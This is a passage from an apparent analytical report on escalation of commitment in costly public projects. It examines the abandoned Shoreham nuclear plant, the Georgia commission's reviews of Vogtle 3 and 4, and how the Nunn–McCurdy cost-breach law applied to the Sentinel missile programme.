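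LILCO first justified the plant by growing demand for electricity. In 1969 it chose a larger reactor, partly because large reactors cost less per unit of capacity, so some of the early increase in the estimated cost was for a bigger plant. According to the Comptroller's figures, the estimate rose 75 percent between 1967 and 1969, but the cost per kilowatt rose about 15 percent.

The decision was still risky. According to the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (1987), the company's vice-president of engineering recommended in 1968 that it defer the project because the regulatory and economic climate was unfavourable. The directors went ahead with the larger reactor. Construction did not begin until 1973, so they had little past spending to protect, but they relied on a forecast that was far too low.

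In the 1970s Long Island also depended entirely on foreign oil for its electricity, which was a good reason to want a nuclear plant. Suffolk County, where the plant stood, spent years encouraging LILCO to build it. But the need for the plant did not make LILCO's forecasts any better. In 1973 LILCO expected to finish in four years. In 1977, after four years of construction, it expected to need three more, and the estimated total cost had doubled. Even an approver who did not understand reactors could see that four years of work had brought completion only one year closer.

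### Whose fault the overrun was

The National Regulatory Research Institute, which advises state commissions, used a management audit to break down the $927 million increase between 1969 and 1977. Labour and engineering services accounted for 54 percent of it, materials for 23 percent and financing costs for 22 percent. LILCO blamed outside events for the rising costs. According to *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018), the company's explanation was that safety rules kept changing, inflation and interest rates soared, and workers had to tear out equipment they had already installed.

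Many other nuclear plants had similar problems. The Institute found that more than two-thirds of the plants it reviewed had cost over twice their first estimates. It thought better management might have saved 4 to 8 percent of the cost at some of them. But the New York Public Service Commission judged that LILCO's imprudence had caused $1.395 billion of Shoreham's cost, about a quarter of the total. Three of its seven members would have put the figure at $1.875 billion or more.

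According to the court's account, the commission found that LILCO had enlarged the reactor without enlarging the structure around it, so workers got in each other's way. In 1976 a task force took charge of part of the reactor building and greatly sped up pipe installation through careful scheduling and close supervision. It disbanded in December, and within a month progress had fallen below its earlier level. The true cost to complete therefore depended partly on how LILCO managed the work, and the commission might have reduced it by demanding better management.

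Suffolk County later accused LILCO of lying to the commission to obtain higher rates, and a jury agreed. In *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Co* (E.D.N.Y. 1989), Judge Jack Weinstein thought LILCO had estimated the completion date in good faith, but out of "misplaced optimism" and a lack of nuclear experience. He still considered the jury's conclusion reasonable, but set the verdict aside because he thought federal racketeering law should not override a state's decisions on electricity rates. A long trial could not settle whether the forecasts were honest, so a commission reviewing the next rate request had little chance of doing so, but it could have compared each forecast with the one before.

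### How the pressure to continue changed

Ross and Staw explain LILCO's persistence with a temporal model, in which different forces keep a project going at different times. At first, its economics are attractive. As results worsen, the psychology of the managers who committed to it matters more. Later, outside politics and the organisation's own survival can keep the project going even when its economics are poor and its managers have doubts.

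The early and late parts of this account fit Shoreham well. LILCO began with a forecast of growing demand and cheap nuclear fuel. By 1984 it was arguing in a federal lawsuit that failing to get an operating licence could bankrupt it. The middle stage is harder to establish, because a manager who cannot admit a mistake and one who sincerely believes a low forecast will both ask for more money, and sincere belief is enough for Weinstein's explanation of the delays. Ross and Staw also studied a single project that was already known to have failed, so their study can illustrate the order of these forces but can't show how many projects follow it.

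The model is still useful for choosing a remedy. Replacing the managers might weaken personal attachment to the project, but their successors would inherit the same debts. Once a company's survival depends on the project, an approver who wants to stop it has to change what cancellation would do to the company.

By August 1983 LILCO had reached this position. John Marburger, who chaired Governor Mario Cuomo's panel investigating the plant, wrote in *Draft Introduction to Shoreham Report* (1983) that he could find no precedent for abandoning a $3.4 billion facility that produced something useful. He attributed LILCO's course to the difficulty of prediction, since nobody had foreseen the oil crises, the halt in regional growth or the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

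A study LILCO had commissioned from the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, predicted that electricity rates would rise by 76 percent if LILCO abandoned Shoreham and by 56 percent if the plant opened. Those increases would leave rates about 13 percent higher without Shoreham than with it, but the study reported a penalty of 34 to 38 percent for abandoning it. In a letter sent with Union Associates' *The LILCO/Hudson Institute Report on Shoreham* (1983), Suffolk County objected that the study had measured the difference against only part of the revenue LILCO would need. The county put the corrected penalty at about 10 percent, and its consultants had estimated 2.2 percent.

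The two sides also disagreed about how much power the plant would produce. LILCO assumed it would produce 62 percent of its maximum output over its first ten years. The county replied that similar reactors cooled by salt water had averaged only 54.5 percent. By then the county firmly opposed the plant, so its figures deserve caution too. But it was right that a study using LILCO's data was not an independent check on LILCO.

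### When past spending affects future income

The $3.4 billion was a sunk cost for Long Island as a whole, but opening the plant would help LILCO turn that spending into future income. According to the county's consultants, New York law prohibited a utility from earning a profit on property that was "neither used nor useful". Patrick Halpin, a former county executive, told News 12's *Power of the People* that the company wanted to get the plant running so that it could start recouping the cost.

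LILCO was not necessarily committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because its future income really did depend on opening the plant. But that income would come from its customers, so an approver acting for both should treat it as a transfer between them, not a benefit of the plant. A requester can therefore reason correctly about its own finances and still recommend a project that is a net loss for everyone combined.

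Interest is easy to misclassify in the same way. Borrowing accounted for $2 billion of Shoreham's final $5.6 billion cost, and interest kept accumulating while the finished plant stood idle. But LILCO would still have owed interest on its existing debt if it had abandoned the plant. Only the revenue lost by waiting and the cost of any further borrowing mattered in choosing between opening the plant and abandoning it.

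In August 1985 LILCO began running the reactor at up to 5 percent of its capacity. The Comptroller reports that managers thought a full operating licence was probable and that further delay would only add to the cost. The tests made the plant radioactive, which made stopping more expensive. Decommissioning cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost another $115 million. LILCO might have avoided much of this expense by settling the plant's future before testing it. The added cost of stopping strengthened the case for going on, as a cancellation penalty does. LILCO, which was requesting the money, had created that cost itself by running the tests.

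### How LILCO got out

LILCO needed an evacuation plan that federal regulators would accept, but Suffolk County withdrew from the planning in 1983 and the state refused to take part in evacuation drills. Public confidence fell further after LILCO's slow response to Hurricane Gloria in 1985 and the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Mike Dawidziak, a political consultant who worked with the opponents, told News 12 that the county legislature had gone from 16–2 in favour of the plant to 17–1 against.

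In 1986 the state legislature created LIPA and gave it the power to take over LILCO and close the plant. LIPA offered $8.75, then $10, then $12 a share in the spring of 1988, and LILCO's directors rejected all three offers. The state also offered an alternative that would leave the company independent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shoreham's sorry saga* described higher electricity rates as a "carrot" held out alongside the takeover bid.

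That May, LILCO agreed to give up Shoreham for $1. In return, it would get rate increases of 5 percent in each of the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Critics attacked the deal as too expensive for customers. In February 1989, the two sides reached a revised agreement that restored the company's finances and let it recover $4.2 billion from customers over 40 years. Shareholders had already absorbed the $1.4 billion that the commission disallowed. In 1994, the average household paid $424 for the abandoned plant, almost a third of its electricity bill.

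If fear of bankruptcy kept LILCO committed to Shoreham, the state had to remove that fear, and it used customers' money to do so. A better cost estimate could not have produced this exit. Matthew Cordaro, a former senior vice-president of LILCO, called the settlement a "sweetheart deal" and thought the company would not have abandoned the plant without one.

It is less clear whether Long Island was right to abandon the plant. LILCO had already paid for it, so abandoning it saved almost no construction money and gave up about 800 megawatts of generating capacity. In April 1989, after the settlement, federal regulators granted Shoreham a full operating licence. Weinstein found that if the county and the state had cooperated, the plant would have been running and LILCO, its shareholders and possibly its customers would have been better off.

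The strongest argument for closing Shoreham was safety. Residents doubted that they could leave a crowded island quickly after an accident, and a decision should account for future risk regardless of how much has been spent. LILCO had been right in 1985 to think a licence was probable, but a licence was not enough to open the plant. A forecast of a project's benefits should allow for the chance that somebody will prevent its use.

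### Vogtle's half-yearly reviews

The Georgia Public Service Commission monitored Vogtle 3 and 4 more regularly, through reports that Georgia Power filed every six months. Georgia Power owned just under half of the two units, and the commission had no authority over the other owners, Oglethorpe Power, MEAG Power and Dalton Utilities.

In its seventeenth report, Georgia Power (2017) asked the commission to approve the money the company had spent in the first half of the year, along with a new cost estimate and schedule. The commission therefore reviewed each instalment after the company had spent it. It could still influence what the company did next, because Georgia Power would be reluctant to build a plant whose cost it could not recover.

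That report came after Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was leading their construction, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Its contract had protected the owners from many overruns, and they now bore most of that risk. In July the owners of two similar reactors under construction in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

Vogtle's owners commissioned an assessment of the schedule, the cost to complete and the consequences of cancelling. Based on it, they unanimously recommended continuing work, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia Power CEO Provides Overview of Recommendation to Move Forward* (2017). These were the right things to compare, but the result depended on whether the forecasts were accurate.

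### The vote of December 2017

On 1 December the commission's staff recommended cancelling the project unless Georgia Power accepted different conditions, because they considered completion uneconomic, according to Power Magazine's *Georgia Regulators*. The construction magazine ENR reported that the staff wanted the commission to cut about $3.9 billion from the amount the company had asked it to accept as reasonable for customers to pay. They blamed many of the costs on poor project management.

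The staff separated the question of how much it would cost to finish the plant from the question of how much of that cost customers should bear. A commission can accept a forecast as realistic without promising that customers will pay that amount.

Moving $3.9 billion in costs from customers to shareholders would not have made the reactors cheaper to build. If completion was uneconomic for Georgia as a whole, it would have remained so, although customers might have been better off. But the condition would have tested Georgia Power's confidence, because a company that expects to finish on budget and profit from doing so has less to fear from a limit on what it can recover.

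Georgia Power also had a financial reason to prefer a larger project. A regulated utility normally earns a return on the money it invests, so an overrun can increase its profit if the commission lets it recover the extra cost from customers. A column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution cited testimony by the state's experts that Vogtle's overruns would bring Georgia Power an extra $5.2 billion in profit over time. The commission therefore needed forecasts from someone other than the company, though this incentive doesn't show that Georgia Power wanted the overruns.

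ENR's *Will PSC Bail Out Georgia Power's Management of Vogtle Project* reported before the vote that commissioners might be preparing to approve completion. They approved it unanimously on 21 December but reduced the return Georgia Power could earn. The Nuclear Information & Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, objected that the commission had failed to question the project throughout its history. That objection is too sweeping, since the staff's criticism was part of the commission's own review, but the commissioners did reject their staff's main condition.

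In an order of January 2018, the commission accepted $7.293 billion of Georgia Power's costs as reasonable. That figure excluded financing and took account of payments from Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, which had guaranteed the contract. Georgia Power had spent about $3.4 billion of the total by the end of 2017 and expected to spend another $3.9 billion.

The formal case for continuing therefore rested on the forecast cost to complete, not on the sum already spent. Individual commissioners may also have been unwilling to waste the first $3.4 billion, but there is no way to tell from the vote. Georgia Power's spending on the same basis eventually passed $10 billion, so the true cost to complete in December 2017 was at least $6.6 billion, over two-thirds more than the company had forecast.

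### What the later forecasts showed

The next table follows Georgia Power's share over the two years after the vote.

| End of year | Spent so far, $ billion | Forecast cost to complete, $ billion | Forecast total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 2018 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 2019 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |

During 2018 Georgia Power spent $1.2 billion on Vogtle, but the forecast cost to complete fell by only $0.1 billion. In the first section's invented project, a pattern like this was the approver's warning that the forecasts were too low. Georgia Power had already acknowledged the problem by raising its forecast of the total cost.

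Over the following year, spending rose by $1.3 billion and the estimated cost to complete fell by the same amount, as it should if the forecast was accurate. But the true cost to complete at the end of 2019 was at least $4.1 billion, not the estimated $2.5 billion. A forecast can look accurate for a year because the company has not yet reached the difficult work or has not updated its estimate of what remains.

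The staff had independent evidence to compare with the company's figures. Georgia Power had adopted a new baseline for the project in April 2019. That November, the staff's expert witnesses, Roetger and Jacobs, warned in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (2019) about the effects of an "overly aggressive schedule". The staff also commissioned separate analyses of the schedule and total cost, including one in *Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (2020). Such checks are more useful than another company forecast because an engineer can inspect unfinished work that does not yet appear in the spending figures.

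Unit 3 began commercial operation on 31 July 2023 and unit 4 on 29 April 2024, about seven years later than planned. The two units cost their owners a combined total of about $35 billion, including financing, but were initially expected to cost about $14 billion.

The commission had put off deciding how much of the overrun customers should pay. In October 2023 the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), prepared for the staff, criticised the project's management, planning, reporting and allowances for risk. By then Georgia Power and the staff had reached an agreement, described in Albany CEO's *PSC’s Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement on Vogtle* (2023). The two sides accepted the $7.293 billion from the 2018 order as prudent, a stricter standard than reasonable, and added $269 million for the pandemic, property taxes and monitoring.

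Under the agreement, customers would pay about $7.56 billion of the construction cost, and Georgia Power would absorb well over $2 billion. This protected customers from most of the overrun beyond the 2017 forecast, but not from earlier overruns. The agreement came too late to affect the decision to continue. If Georgia Power had known in 2017 that it would bear those costs, it might have made a more cautious forecast or asked for different terms.

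### Was Vogtle worth finishing?

The best case for finishing Vogtle starts with the two reactors Georgia now has, which can supply about 2,200 megawatts in any weather, produce almost no carbon dioxide while running, and should last at least 60 years. Their fuel costs depend little on the price of natural gas. South Carolina's customers, by contrast, have been paying for two reactors that have never produced any electricity.

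Demand has also grown. In December 2025 the Georgia commission approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly because the company expected data centres to increase demand rapidly. If the owners had cancelled Vogtle in 2017, Georgia would now need replacement power while many other buyers want turbines, transformers and construction workers.

But the commissioners did not know in 2017 that this demand would appear. It makes the finished plant more valuable, but it cannot show that the original decision was sound. The money could instead have paid for other power stations or for reducing electricity use, and a fair comparison has to include what those would have delivered.

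A rough calculation shows how much the low forecast mattered. Georgia Power's share of the reactors is about 1,000 megawatts, which yields 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year at 90 percent of full output. The calculation assumes that each remaining dollar of spending costs customers eight cents a year in interest and repayment.

| Cost to complete | Annual cost | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
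| $3.9 billion, forecast at the end of 2017 | $312 million | $39 |
| $6.6 billion or more, actual at the end of 2017 | $528 million or more | $67 or more |
| $4.1 billion or more, actual at the end of 2019 | $328 million or more | $42 or more |

These figures leave out fuel, staff and interest during construction, so the electricity would cost more. The commissioners could reasonably have paid extra at $39 for clean power that did not depend on gas prices, but this would have been much harder to defend at $67 while gas was cheap. By the end of 2019 the owners had spent enough to make finishing far more attractive, even on the true figure. Finishing may have become worthwhile at some point between those two dates, although a different interest rate or gas price would change when that happened.

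As in the invented project, the last few approvals were probably sensible and the doubtful decisions came earlier. Even in 2017, before the final cost was known, the staff thought the available evidence showed that completion was uneconomic.

### An abandoned plant and a finished one

If cost to complete were the only test, there was a much stronger case for opening Shoreham in 1989 than for continuing Vogtle in 2017. LILCO had finished Shoreham and federal regulators were ready to license it, while Georgia Power still had most of its spending on Vogtle ahead. Cost to complete therefore does not support classifying Shoreham as escalation and Vogtle as successful persistence.

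The difference was that Georgia's government supported Vogtle, while Suffolk County and New York State refused to help with evacuation at Shoreham. Shoreham's opponents could prevent LILCO from earning anything on its investment, so each further dollar was less likely to produce a benefit. Engineering problems made Vogtle late and expensive, but its owners had good reason to expect to be able to use it.

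The companies also raised their money under different rules. LILCO said it could not recover interest from customers during much of Shoreham's construction. A 2009 Georgia law let Georgia Power charge customers for Vogtle's financing costs years before the reactors produced any electricity. This reduced the total interest bill and made the company less dependent on opening the plant quickly. But customers also bore part of the cost of delays, which weakened the company's incentive to avoid delays.

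## The Sentinel missile and the law that forces a second approval

Georgia's commission had wide discretion over how to respond when Vogtle's estimated cost rose, but the Pentagon has less with its most expensive weapons. If a weapon's cost per unit rises far enough, federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to end the programme unless the Secretary approves it again in writing. The Sentinel, a nuclear missile that the US Air Force is developing, reached that point in January 2024. The Pentagon approved it again six months later, when its estimated cost was $140.9 billion, up from an original $77.7 billion.

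### Permission from the Pentagon, money from Congress

A large weapon programme needs permission from the Pentagon and money from Congress, which come on different schedules. The Pentagon gives permission at three milestones. After Milestone A a programme matures its technology and reduces the main risks, after Milestone B it begins engineering and manufacturing development, and after Milestone C it begins production. For the most expensive programmes, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment usually makes these decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

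Milestone B matters most for cost because that is normally when the Pentagon sets the original baseline for measuring later growth. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early.

Congress funds development one year at a time, so the Pentagon still has to request money for each year's work after a programme passes Milestone B. Finished weapons normally come under a stricter rule called full funding. Congress votes the entire expected cost of a usable item, such as an aircraft or a missile, in the year the Pentagon orders it, even if the manufacturer needs several years to build it. Under incremental funding, Congress instead votes part of the item's cost each year until it is finished. The Navy pays for aircraft carriers this way because the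 full price of one would take up too much of a single year's shipbuilding budget.

Full funding makes it harder to use Robert Moses's method of starting with a fraction of the money. Congress sees the price of a whole ship before construction starts, so nobody can use a half-built ship to press it for the rest the following year. But that price is a forecast, and if the ship costs more, the Navy asks for the extra money when the ship is already partly built. Full funding also applies to each item or batch, not to the whole programme. Congress can pay in full for twenty missiles and still have to decide the next year whether to buy twenty more, after the development money has been spent.

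### What triggers a second approval

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy proposed their law in the early 1980s, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. At first it only required the Pentagon to report cost growth to Congress. McCurdy expected the prospect of a bad reaction to make officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower was less hopeful and compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a 2016 history of the law by the Congressional Research Service, records both views.

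Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, a rise in either of two measures of cost per unit can breach the limits. The first measure includes development, procurement and construction, and the second includes only procurement.

| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

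Congress added the last column in a law for fiscal year 2006, because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline. A programme could let its unit cost rise by 14 percent and then reset the baseline. Doing this four times would raise the cost by 69 percent. When the Pentagon had to count from the original baseline, 11 programmes that had reported no breach turned out to have significant breaches.

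A significant breach requires only a report, but since 2009 a critical breach has carried a presumption that the programme will end. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary must find the root cause of the growth and estimate the cost of completing the programme, both as it stands and with reasonable changes to its requirements. The Secretary must also estimate roughly what any reasonable alternative would cost. The programme then ends unless the Secretary certifies to Congress that:

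- it is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability to meet the military requirement;
- the Pentagon's independent cost office has found the new estimates reasonable;
- it has a higher priority than the programmes that must lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control its costs.

A certified programme loses its latest milestone approval, and the Secretary must restructure it. New contracts generally have to wait until the programme passes the milestone again, although the official in charge can allow exceptions. The original baseline can be revised only after a critical breach.

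The trigger has an advantage over the safeguard in the first section, a review held once spending reaches the original estimate. Nunn–McCurdy limits apply to the forecast, which can rise well before the money is spent. In the invented project, the forecast total has risen 25 percent, from 80 to 100, by the third request, when the approver has spent only 40. If reviewers then discovered that the true cost to complete was 120, they could still refuse to pay it for something worth 100.

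But they would have to make that comparison, and none of the five conditions requires it. The Secretary certifies that a weapon is essential and that nothing cheaper would do the job, but never has to state what the job is worth. If "essential" means worth any likely price, the only financial question left is whether another weapon could meet the same requirement for less.

### Why cost per unit can mislead

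A program's unit cost includes money already spent, so it can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 small bombs of one type, then cut the order to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over about half as many bombs. This raised the official unit cost by 17 percent and caused a significant breach.

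Congress partly fixed this in 2012. A programme can now keep its milestone approval after a critical breach if a smaller order accounts for almost all of the cost increase. The exception does not apply if the Pentagon cut the order because costs were rising. Buying fewer of something that has become too expensive is often sensible, but a programme that does so can still face the full procedure.

Managers can also change an order to stay below the limits. The Marine Corps reportedly reduced a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Cutting an order usually raises the average cost, so this could work only if the dropped helicopters were unusually expensive. An average can also hide cost growth in individual units. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by 22.9 and 24.0 percent, but the programme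 as a whole had not breached the limits.

Finally, the act leaves out the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A programme can therefore stay within the act's limits by choosing a design that is cheap to buy but expensive to run.

### Sentinel's estimate nearly doubles

The Air Force wants Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III, a missile more than 50 years old that sits in underground silos in the Great Plains. The programme covers 659 missiles, including spares and test missiles, as well as silos, launch centres and communications. When Sentinel passed Milestone B in September 2020, its estimated cost was about $77.7 billion (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

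On 18 January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical cost breach. The cost per missile had grown by at least 37 percent to about $162 million, according to Defense News' *Air Force's next nuclear missile at risk after costs spike* (2024). William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, then led the review that the law requires. On 8 July he certified the programme, and the Department of Defense announced a new cost estimate of $140.9 billion.

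| Estimate | Programme, $ billion | Per missile, $ million | Rise since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 77.7 | 118 | – |
| January 2024 notice | About 107 | 162 | At least 37% |
| Old plan, before restructuring | About 160 | About 243 | About 106% |
| Modified plan, July 2024 | 140.9 | 214 | 81% |

The January total and most of the costs per missile come from multiplying or dividing by 659. The official figure of 81 percent is correct for the modified plan, since $140.9 billion is 1.81 times $77.7 billion. Liang (2024), in *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, reports that the $141 billion is in 2020 dollars, so inflation since 2020 explains none of the rise, and the government will pay more than $141 billion once inflation is included.

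The review more than doubled the reported cost growth in under six months. It included an estimate from the Pentagon's independent cost office, which had less reason than the Air Force to keep the figure low. Cost growth of 37 percent would still have triggered a review, but without the new estimate LaPlante would have been deciding about a programme that seemed $34 billion cheaper.

Most of the cost growth came from the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them, not from the missile. LaPlante acknowledged that in September 2020 the design of this ground segment had not reached the maturity expected at a preliminary design review. The Pentagon had therefore approved full development and set a baseline before anyone knew in much detail what it would have to build. It had not attempted anything similar for about 50 years, so it had few recent projects to compare the forecast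 with.

In 2006, long before Sentinel, Gary Payton, who oversaw the Air Force's space programmes, described how such estimates arise in a presentation called *Nunn-McCurdys Aren't Fun*. He explained that an understated cost leads to a low budget, and companies then bid below that budget. The government keeps changing the work, and five to ten years later it recognises that the real cost is a multiple of the bid. This can happen without anyone lying, though a company that bids honestly will probably lose the contract.

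### Alternatives and past spending

According to Tirpak (2024), in *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review as Costs Jump 81%*, LaPlante said the reviewers had examined four or five options, including keeping Minuteman III until 2070 and using different combinations of fixed and mobile launchers. He said each option either had a "prohibitive" cost compared with restructuring Sentinel or failed to meet the military's operational requirements.

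That answer depends heavily on the requirements. If the armed forces write them around a new missile in hardened silos, few alternatives can meet them. The requirements were partly flexible, since the modified plan had a smaller, simpler launch facility, which LaPlante expected to save money and time. An approver could have asked how much each remaining requirement added to the cost. The law requires a cost estimate for the programme with reasonable changes, but not for each requirement.

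Officials did not defend Sentinel by pointing to what they had already spent. In 2024 most of its bill was still to come, and stopping would have saved most of the $141 billion. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's head of acquisition, said that all of the cost growth was in the future and that the Air Force knew about it because the ground design had advanced. He expected none of it within the next five years or so. Tennessee–Tombigbee's supporters, by contrast, could argue in 1981 that half the canal was already paid for.

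The sunk-cost effect is therefore a weak explanation for Sentinel's survival. LaPlante took office in 2022 and had not made the 2020 decision, so attachment to an earlier choice doesn't explain much either. He argued that the risks of failing to modernise the nuclear forces outweighed the cost. General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, added that missiles spread over a wide area are difficult for an enemy to target. Both arguments are about the future, and an approver who accepted them might have approved Sentinel at $141 billion in 2020.

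The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, collected the opposite view in *Sentinel ICBM Costs "Unacceptable and Unsustainable," Say Critics* (2024). The arguments from LaPlante and Slife are hard to test because nobody quantified them.

The condition about priorities was meant to add some of the missing discipline by making the Secretary weigh Sentinel against the programmes that would lose money to pay for it. But Hunter said that the Air Force would decide what to cut "far down the road", not before the programme reached Milestone B again. LaPlante had therefore certified that Sentinel mattered more than programmes nobody had yet identified. That is consistent if Sentinel outranks everything else the Air Force buys, but it is much easier to agree to than a choice between Sentinel and a named aircraft.

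### Waiting for the new baseline

Hunter expected the restructuring to take 18 to 24 months, with work continuing in the meantime. In May 2025, ten months after the certification, the Air Force said Sentinel would need new silos because trying to reuse the old ones would delay it further. The cost office had found the $140.9 billion estimate reasonable before the Air Force announced this major change to the part of the programme that had caused most of the overrun.

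In February 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor that had examined the canal, reported in its *National Security Snapshot* (2026) that Sentinel would cost at least $141 billion and that the actual cost was still uncertain. The Air Force had not finished designing the launch facility, and neither it nor the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, had settled the software design. The first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. GAO also found that the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of moving from the old missile to the new one, although it must replace more than 600 facilities in five states while keeping the existing force ready for use.

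The delay affects the comparison with alternatives. GAO reported that the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. If so, it will pay for Sentinel and also for much of the life extension that LaPlante's reviewers had considered as a substitute. The cost of completing Sentinel should then be compared with the extra cost of keeping the old missiles from 2050 to 2070. That extra cost could still be very high, because the Air Force uses up parts in test flights every year and may run short of them.

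In September 2026 the Air Force stacked an inert Sentinel upright at a test pad in California and said its subsystems were on track for flight tests in 2027, earlier than GAO's date (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The missile was never the main source of the overrun, so an approver who sees it complete on a pad and concludes that the project is well on its way could be responding to the completion effect and overlooking the silos.

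By 5 December 2026 the Pentagon had still not restored Milestone B, although an official described the decision as near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new cost estimate, also late, was not yet ready. The $141 billion figure from the July 2024 certification was still in general use almost 29 months later.

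This gap weakens the second approval. The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's baselines along with its milestone, so further cost growth apparently can't cause a breach until new baselines are set. The estimate adopted at the new Milestone B will become the baseline. If that were $141 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach would come at about $176 billion, or 2.3 times the 2020 estimate. Congress can still refuse the yearly money, but it will have no legal trigger for doing so unless somebody retains the 2020 estimate alongside the new one.

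### How often a breach ends a programme

Critical breaches rarely end programmes. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counts 39 between 1997 and 2009, and the Congressional Research Service lists another 13 from 2010 to 2015. It links four of the 52, about 8 percent, to a cancellation: a naval missile defence system in 2001, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, and later a presidential helicopter and an army radio.

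The share of programmes ended by a breach depends on which cancellations are counted. GAO found that 47 programmes had some kind of breach by 2009. The Pentagon declined to recertify two of them and ended five others, but GAO could not tell whether breaches had caused those five cancellations. The presidential helicopter is one of the five, so even the figure of four is open to dispute. If breaches were decisive in all seven cases, the share is 15 percent.

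The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticises the law as reactive in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* and cites the four terminations. It compares them with 37 programmes that it says had breaches after 2007, but 37 is the number of breaches, and 13 of those were only "significant" breaches, which carry no threat of termination.

A low rate of cancellation does not prove that the Pentagon approves too much. Suppose a weapon is worth $160 million, and its estimated cost rises from $100 million to $125 million after the Pentagon has spent $30 million. The increase is a critical breach, but finishing the weapon would cost another $95 million, which is less than it is worth. A rational approver would certify many programmes like this one.

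The rate also leaves out programmes that never reached a breach. Breaches fell from an average of about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that one reason may be that troubled programmes were cancelled or curtailed. If officials end the worst programmes before they breach, the remaining ones will be better on average and will more often deserve to survive. The law might then be working well because officials fear a breach, even if no programme is ever terminated after one. But the same fear could equally lead managers to conceal cost growth or rearrange an order.

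Repeated breaches are a worse sign than a single breach. Of GAO's 47 programmes, 18 breached more than once, and a missile-warning satellite programme breached four times. Some repeat breaches were probably significant breaches that grew into critical ones, which would count the same overrun twice. But if a programme breached three or four times, its cost must have kept growing after someone had revised the estimate.

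Many breaches also come late. In the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2007–2015, 20 of the 37 occurred during production, when the Pentagon had already paid for most of the development. Certifying a programme may then be right even if starting it was a mistake. Sentinel's breach came unusually early, which made it a better test of whether the law can stop a programme. Sentinel survived. The other Air Force programme that had a critical breach in 2024, a helicopter for guarding the missile fields, apparently survived too, since GAO still included it among current programmes in July 2026 (*MH-139 Suffers ‘Critical’ Cost Breach; Sentinel ‘Halfway’ Through Its Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

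### Programmes that did stop

The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter is the clearest case in which a breach led to a cancellation. The Pentagon notified Congress in July 2008 and ended the programme soon afterwards. Pete Geren, the Secretary of the Army, said that the Army had chosen Bell Helicopter based on a cost and schedule that were no longer valid, and that the Army had a duty to find another way to meet the need. Geren treated the new price as a new proposal, which is the protection against a low ball suggested earlier. It helped that helicopters are easier to replace than a national missile force, and that the Army could seek another design without giving up aerial scouting.

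The Navy stopped a larger programme without waiting for the law to require it. In November 2025 it cancelled the last four of the six Constellation-class frigates it had ordered, after the first had fallen about three years behind schedule. The shipyard had not begun building those four, and work continued on the two it had started. Because each ship can be used without the others, the Navy could cancel those it had spent little on and still expect to use the rest. It soon chose a different frigate, based on a Coast Guard cutter, so it did not have to argue that it could do without frigates.

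Sentinel has fewer stopping points. The Air Force could buy fewer missiles, but it would still need the software, the command system and a working design for the silos. A smaller order would also raise the cost per missile.

Evidence from users can help to end a programme, though it may come too late to save much money. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes an augmented-reality headset that the Army developed for seven years. Soldiers had criticised the first version in operational tests, but the Army went ahead with production and did not test the second version in the same way. According to an Army evaluation, soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. The Army now has almost 10,000 headsets in storage. Judging by GAO's figures for software, the whole effort cost about $1.3 billion.

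This decision was easier because soldiers lost nothing by keeping their existing equipment. The Army also moved the remaining money and the contract to a new headset programme, with the technology company Anduril replacing Microsoft, so officials did not have to say that the idea itself had failed. Because the new programme's accounts exclude spending on the old one, an approver who wants to know what the Army has paid for a usable headset will have to add the two together.

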